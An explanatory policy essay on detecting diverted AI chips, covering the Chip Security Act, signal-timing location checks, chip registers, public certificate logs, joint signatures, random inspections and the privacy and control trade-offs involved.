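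BIS finds diverted chips through trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained, but Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* reports that Congress approved a 23 per cent increase in the bureau's 2026 budget. American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging is of little use once a smuggler has repacked the servers, as Company-1 allegedly did.

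The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make checks after export a general requirement. A House committee approved a version in March 2026, which is quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require every covered chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal diversion. The term is broad enough to cover regular audits at the buyer's site as well as location signals from the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it would even include attestations by companies, which seem similar to end-user statements.

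The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. In July, lawmakers had moved to add it and two other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, over Beijing's objections (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December they received the last approval they needed, from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, so the requirement could still change.

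Supporters of location checks argue that the government cannot enforce export controls without knowing where the chips are. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". CSET's researchers make a more limited case that location checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evading the checks, but they think nobody can know how much smuggling this would deter. Of the methods they reviewed, only physical inspections and a system that times signals between the chip and trusted servers met all their criteria. In their simulations of more than ten million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timed signals.

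The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this, but its plans make the objection harder to sustain. On 30 November it announced that some AI data centres outside the United States would have to use its software to verify the location and identity of their chips.

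Rehman, a blogger who says they have no legal expertise, objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits and does not require surprise ones. The brokers allegedly prepared the replicas in Company-1's warehouse ahead of a government inspection, which supports this objection. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls can replace enforcement by institutions, and whether foreign customers would still trust American technology.

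Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware are unlikely to hold China back for long, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. This argument would apply even if no chips were diverted. American policy has also been inconsistent. The Commerce Department has approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including H200s, one of the two models that Hsu admitted smuggling.

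Location checks also cannot stop a Chinese company from renting chips in another country over the internet, which requires no shipment. According to Faisal, the AI Overwatch Act, one of the two other bills that lawmakers want to add to the defence bill, is also meant to address this workaround.

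## What traceability would stop false device certificates

Officials can use a location check to find out where a chip is, but not whether it checks proofs or whether its certificate is true. A traceability scheme for proof-checking devices would also have to record each chip's manufacture, key, certificate and owners. Each of these measures would block only some laundering routes.

### Counting chips at the factory

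*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests giving every advanced chip a unique identifier and keeping it on a register from fabrication to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium and plutonium. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips of the 14-nanometre generation or better, so inspectors would have few sites to cover.

Inspectors would run a mass balance, comparing the number of working chips that left the factories with the number that owners had registered, stored or destroyed. Serial numbers would make the result much more useful than it is for diamonds. If 5,000 chips were missing, investigators could look up their serial numbers in the register and search for them, whereas nobody can identify the stones when carats are missing from a country's figures.

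Ordinary mistakes can also put a chip on the list of missing chips. Suppose the factories make one million chips, and 0.5 per cent of the records are wrong because a clerk mistyped a number or a distributor forgot to report a sale. Then 5,000 chips are unaccounted for even in a year without smuggling. If smugglers take another 1,000, the list grows to 6,000, and inspectors may put the increase down to more clerical errors. They can find the smuggled chips only by working through most of the list.

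A factory count would catch most unrecorded production if inspectors could see the test results for faulty chips. The cost depends on how closely they watch. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies used to have employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse, and it is hard to do for millions of chips. A register would be cheaper because manufacturers already number their products, but every later owner would have to report to it.

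The count would still miss secret factories and customers who lie about who they are. CSIS cites an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. TSMC presumably knew how many chips it had made, so a count at the factory would have shown none missing.

### A key that never leaves the chip

A serial number on a label can end up on the wrong machine, as it allegedly did in Company-1's warehouse. To prevent this, the issuer can tie the number to a key that the chip generates. During factory testing, a circuit in the chip turns electrical noise into a random secret key, stores it and sends out only the matching public key. The certificate then lists both the serial number and the public key.

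A replica or a relabelled chip can't sign with the key that belongs to its label, so it fails the first attestation. Keys are also much harder to copy, because the factory never has a list of secret keys that could leak, as some phone makers' keys did. A thief would have to extract each key from the silicon in a laboratory.

The circuit is cheap. Separate security chips that create their own keys can cost less than a dollar, although an AI chip would need the circuit built in. Older hardware is the greater expense because owners might have to replace it. Nvidia's own tracking tool relies on signed self-reporting that works only on the company's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

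This measure does little against a dishonest factory. The factory could design the noise circuit to generate only about a trillion possible keys, in a pattern it knows. The keys would look random to an outside tester, but the factory could try each one until it found the match for a chip's public key. Even a key generated honestly only identifies the chip that is responding and doesn't show whether that chip checks proofs.

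### Publishing every certificate

In 2011 Google learned of DigiNotar's false certificate only after a user in Iran reported a browser warning. Its engineers then developed certificate transparency, a system of public logs in which anyone can look up the certificates authorities issue. Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends a preliminary version to at least two logs. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to log it, usually within 24 hours, and the authority attaches these promises to the final certificate. Chrome and Safari reject a certificate that lacks them.

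The logs are append-only, so the operator can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones unnoticed. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each certificate. It then combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one hash represents the whole log. Changing any entry would change this final hash. To prove that a log of a million certificates contains a particular one, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves roughly one. A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so those who monitor it have to compare the final hashes they receive.

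The system has caught serious failures. In September 2015 Google found logged certificates for its own web address that a subsidiary of the security company Symantec had created without permission during a test. Symantec later found more than 2,600 other improper test certificates, and after further failures Chrome stopped trusting the company's certificates in 2018. But logs are useful only if someone checks them. The certificates that Fina issued for Cloudflare's address were in public logs starting in 2024, and Cloudflare's own monitoring missed them for more than a year.

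If regulators rejected every device certificate that was missing from a public log, an issuer could no longer certify chips in secret. If an intruder deleted the issuer's files, as happened at DigiNotar, the log would still have copies of the certificates. Other governments could compare the number of certificates with the factory's chip count and spot two certificates for the same serial number. A million certificates of two kilobytes each would take up only two gigabytes.

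A log entry would not show that a chip in a distant data centre lacked its checking circuit. Like a blockchain used to track diamonds, the log protects the issuer's original entry from later changes, even if that entry was false.

### Signatures from more than one state

A scheme can require issuers in several states to sign each certificate, which makes a false one harder to enter. The cryptography for this is well established. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar use of multiple signatures, so that no single party could start training a very powerful model.

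In the earlier example, 60 issuers that each had a 1 per cent chance per year of certifying a false device gave a launderer a 45 per cent chance of finding a willing one. Requiring signatures from two issuers cuts that chance to about 12 per cent, and requiring three cuts it to about 2 per cent. Choosing the issuers by lot lowers it further. If two of the 60 are willing, only one of the 1,770 possible pairs contains both.

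These figures hold only if the issuers judge independently. The signatures should therefore come from states with some reason to distrust each other, and each state needs its own inspectors at the factory. The main drawback is that a manufacturer would have to let a rival country's inspectors see its trade secrets.

If five states all had to sign a certificate, any one of them could also block an honest factory's chips, much as one participant can block a decision in the Kimberley Process. If three of the five signatures were enough, a launderer would need three weak issuers, and blocking a chip would also take three states. Joint signatures would make it much harder for a careless or corrupt authority to certify bad chips, but inspectors from all five states could still miss the same well-hidden defect.

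### Timing a signal to the chip

After the sale, regulators could ask each chip for a new attestation every day and time its reply to estimate where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. If the exchange takes t milliseconds, then:

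maximum distance = 300 km × t ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of the server, because the signal can't travel faster than light. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because light would need more than 17 milliseconds for the round trip.

A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away, that the network is busy, or that the owner is delaying the answer on purpose. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near a server, but it can't show where a missing chip has gone. It also needs servers fairly close to every honest data centre.

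Signals in ordinary cables travel at roughly two-thirds of the speed of light, so regulators who assume cable speeds can place a chip within a smaller circle around the server. But Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a smuggler could use spare fibre and fast connections to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. Faster cables can't defeat a limit based on the speed of light, but an attacker could get around it by taking over one of the servers or answering from a nearby computer with a copied key.

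*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concludes that locating chips by timing is much less precise than using GPS but harder to fake. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across the strait.

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' new software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, or at most $12.50 per chip each year if spread over a million chips. They think such a system could be running in about a year, and a rough version already works on the H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years. It also points out that sufficiently secure guarantee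 processors would make location checks unnecessary, because regulators could rely on the chips to obey the rules anywhere. Until such processors exist, a chip that disappears may be on its way to a laboratory that will try to break its protections.

### Owners, silent chips and revocation

A timing system can't reach a chip in a crate or a warehouse. If a smuggler diverts a chip before anyone installs it, regulators will receive no report from it, and they will notice only if they have a list of chips that should be reporting.

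Nvidia says its location software, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by November 2026. The software can confirm that honest customers still have their chips, but someone who buys smuggled chips will not install it.

The version of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes would require a report to the Commerce Department whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, so a missing confirmation would give investigators a lead. The same version allows the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user but doesn't require it to, and Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory. Stronger mechanisms could take up to four years, because the department would have two years to assess them and another two to require them.

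A register could also follow chips through later sales. Buyer and seller would both confirm each transfer, and the buyer would have the chip sign a fresh random number once it was installed. This would make it harder to sell a chip secretly to a banned buyer, or to claim a sale that never happened. It would also show officials who was buying. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Drug makers do use AI, but purchases on that scale would have justified an inquiry.

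Resellers would have to do most of the work. Avellar and Grunewald describe a trade with a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world, and doubt that every foreign government would help to enforce the records. A refundable deposit might give owners a reason to cooperate. For example, the buyer of a $40,000 chip could pay $2,000 and get back $400 a year for five years, as long as the register stayed correct. A smuggler who expected to earn more than $2,000 per chip would accept losing the deposit, but investigators could tell from the unclaimed money which chips to look for.

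When a chip fails these checks, the authority can revoke its certificate. If chips also needed regular signed permission to keep running, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes, the authority could switch off a whole diverted batch by withholding that permission.

### Inspecting chips at random

Somebody still has to look at the hardware, because a dishonest factory can make a chip that gives all the right answers. If a share f of the devices is false, one device chosen at random is genuine with probability 1 − f. The chance that n such devices are all genuine is (1 − f)ⁿ, so:

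chance of finding at least one false device = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 1 per cent false devices, 299 inspections give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The number hardly depends on how many devices there are, as long as there are many more than the inspectors examine. But it rises quickly when false devices are rarer:

| Share of false devices | False devices among one million | Inspections for a 95 per cent chance |
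|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 |

The formula assumes that every device is equally likely to be selected and that inspectors recognise every false one they see. If they recognise only half, they need twice as many inspections. If the owner chooses the devices, the formula does not apply. An owner with 990,000 genuine chips can show inspectors 299 of them, or 29,956, with no chance that they will find a false one.

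Owners also gain some choice over what inspectors see if they know when the inspectors are coming. Avellar and Grunewald note that one defendant in the Supermicro case allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone who receives them, check the labels for tampering and make sure the machines work. Inspectors can use serial numbers as a quick first test, then confirm the result by having a running chip sign a message.

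Owners could also send chips to the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald propose that officials draw serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. This should disrupt data centres very little. One American supercomputing centre with 1,056 advanced GPUs replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year because of faults. Recalling 299 chips out of a million would affect another 0.03 per cent.

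Avellar and Grunewald rate random returns as highly effective, but CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that mail-in inspections were not secure enough to meet the centre's criteria. A 48-hour deadline seems generous, since a courier could fly a chip from southern China to Singapore in an afternoon. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established shipping company, which makes this harder. Officials could also measure how long a signal takes to reach the chip when they send the request, before the owner can move it.

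Video inspections spare inspectors a trip to the data centre, but AI can now generate convincing live video of one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having staff do unpredictable things on camera, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

None of these inspections would reveal a missing checking circuit. If researchers learn to compare a dismantled chip reliably with its design, laboratory tests would be the best defence against a corrupt factory whose chips pass every electronic check. Destroying 299 chips for these tests, at $40,000 each, would cost about $12 million, or 0.03 per cent of the value of a million chips.

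Random inspection can't find chips that are missing from the register, because inspectors draw their sample from it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a similar problem in Iraq, where it failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this failure partly to the agency's heavy reliance on inspecting facilities, and note that it later began to assess everything it knew about a country.

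### Routes and measures compared

The table shows how far each measure would block each laundering route, assuming that joint issuers do their own inspections. It leaves out forged certificates, which fail the ordinary signature check.

| Laundering route | Factory count | Key made in the chip | Public log | Joint signatures | Checks after sale | Random inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer certifies a chip that doesn't check proofs | No | No | Partly | Mostly | No | Partly |
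| Copied key vouches for another machine | No | Mostly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Uncertified chips work beside certified ones | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Factory makes unrecorded chips | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Dealer relabels chips or displays replicas | Partly | Mostly | No | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Owner sells a chip to a banned buyer | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

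The least protected route is the use of uncertified chips beside certified ones. A factory count would leave fewer unaccounted-for chips for sale, and an inspector visiting the site where chips are used might notice uncertified ones, but old and foreign chips would remain available. Detecting those would depend mainly on power meters. Sales to banned buyers are also hard to stop, because the chip, its key and its certificate are all genuine.

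The measures depend on one another. Inspectors can't draw a random sample without a register, and the register is only as reliable as the factory count. The public log lets other governments check both. Any one measure adopted alone to save money would therefore lose much of its value. Timing checks come closest to being useful alone, but they still need a list of the chips that should reply.

### How much leakage matters

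A scheme that stopped 99 per cent of conflict diamonds would largely have worked, because it would have cut UNITA's income from $300 million a year to $3 million, too little to keep a large army in the field. The harm from conflict diamonds is roughly proportional to the amount sold, so stopping each extra carat reduces the harm a little.

The harm from AI chips may instead depend on whether one group has enough of them. An error rate of 0.5 per cent would leave 5,000 chips in a million unaccounted for. Suppose these were all as powerful as the H100 and ended up in one data centre. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that. Together the chips would take about six days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which one version of Trager and colleagues' proposal would require a licence, and about 19 months to perform 10²⁶. With 10,000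 chips, or 1 per cent of the million, each would take half as long.

The leakage that a scheme can tolerate depends on how much computing a dangerous system needs. Nobody knows that amount, and it falls as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Meanwhile, leakage of 1 per cent means more chips as the total stock grows. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the most powerful AI supercomputers of early 2026. If the world had 20 million such chips, 1 per cent would be 200,000, nearly enough for another.

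Nuclear inspectors have long had to deal with measurement errors large enough to hide a theft or diversion. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore can't rely on accounts alone, and also use seals, cameras and visits.

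Scattered chips are less worrying than the same number in one place. If 100 buyers each have 100 smuggled chips, none of them can train a very large model quickly, and training one jointly over ordinary networks would also be slow. A scheme can therefore concentrate on large diversions, which random inspection is best at finding. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of m false or missing devices in a registered stock of N, inspectors need to sample about 3N ÷ m devices. If 5,000 devices are false or missing, the sample is about 600 for a stock of one million and 12,000 for a stock of 20 million. Detection also has to be fast, since an annual inspection would come far too late to interrupt a six-day training run.

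Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be valuable even if smugglers can evade it, so long as it makes smuggling more expensive. This is convincing for export controls, which aim to slow a rival down, but less so for a rule meant to ensure that nobody runs a dangerous program on hardware that doesn't check proofs. A wealthy government could pay twice the normal price for its chips and still break that rule.

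### Privacy, cost and control

Competitors could use a register of chips, owners and locations to work out how much computing power a company had bought, and foreign intelligence services could use it to find military data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper limits could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They suggest restricting verification to projects that use thousands of chips and analysing the data in ways that keep it confidential.

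A certificate log can also omit owners' names. It could publish only a hash of each serial number combined with a secret random number, so that outsiders can't hash every possible serial number and look for matches. Governments could then count the certificates without learning who had the chips. Investigators would still need the owners' names when a chip went missing, so somebody would have to keep and protect a list of them.

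Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location data is unlikely to justify the intrusion of collecting it. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or belong to an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. This is a sound objection to treating location as proof of a violation, but investigators could still use it as a lead.

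Cost is a weaker objection to the electronic measures than to inspections. The timing servers and the public log would cost a tiny fraction of the price of the chips, but people who visit data centres need salaries, training and permission to enter. Avellar and Grunewald report that the American government requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 financial year, and think even this would not be enough. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, but no such system exists yet. Auditors hired by data centres would need close supervision, because their income would depend on the companies they were checking.

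The hardest objection is that other countries would depend on the goodwill of the countries that make the chips. Under the arrangement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a group of allied states would produce all the latest chips and could require location checks and remote shut-off in them. A government that feared losing its data centres in a political dispute might prefer less advanced chips of its own, which would be outside the register.

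Nvidia has campaigned against such powers with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, from the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies that the bill expressly does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". That is a good answer for location checks, but not for proof-checking devices, which are designed to refuse some programs.

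Shared control is a better reply. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If a shut-off needed signatures from three of five states, including some that import chips, the country that made a chip could not disable it alone. Importing states would also need to inspect the design and the factory for a hidden switch that bypassed the signatures. Chip-making states would have to give up part of an advantage that the United States now uses against China, and they have shown little sign of wanting to.
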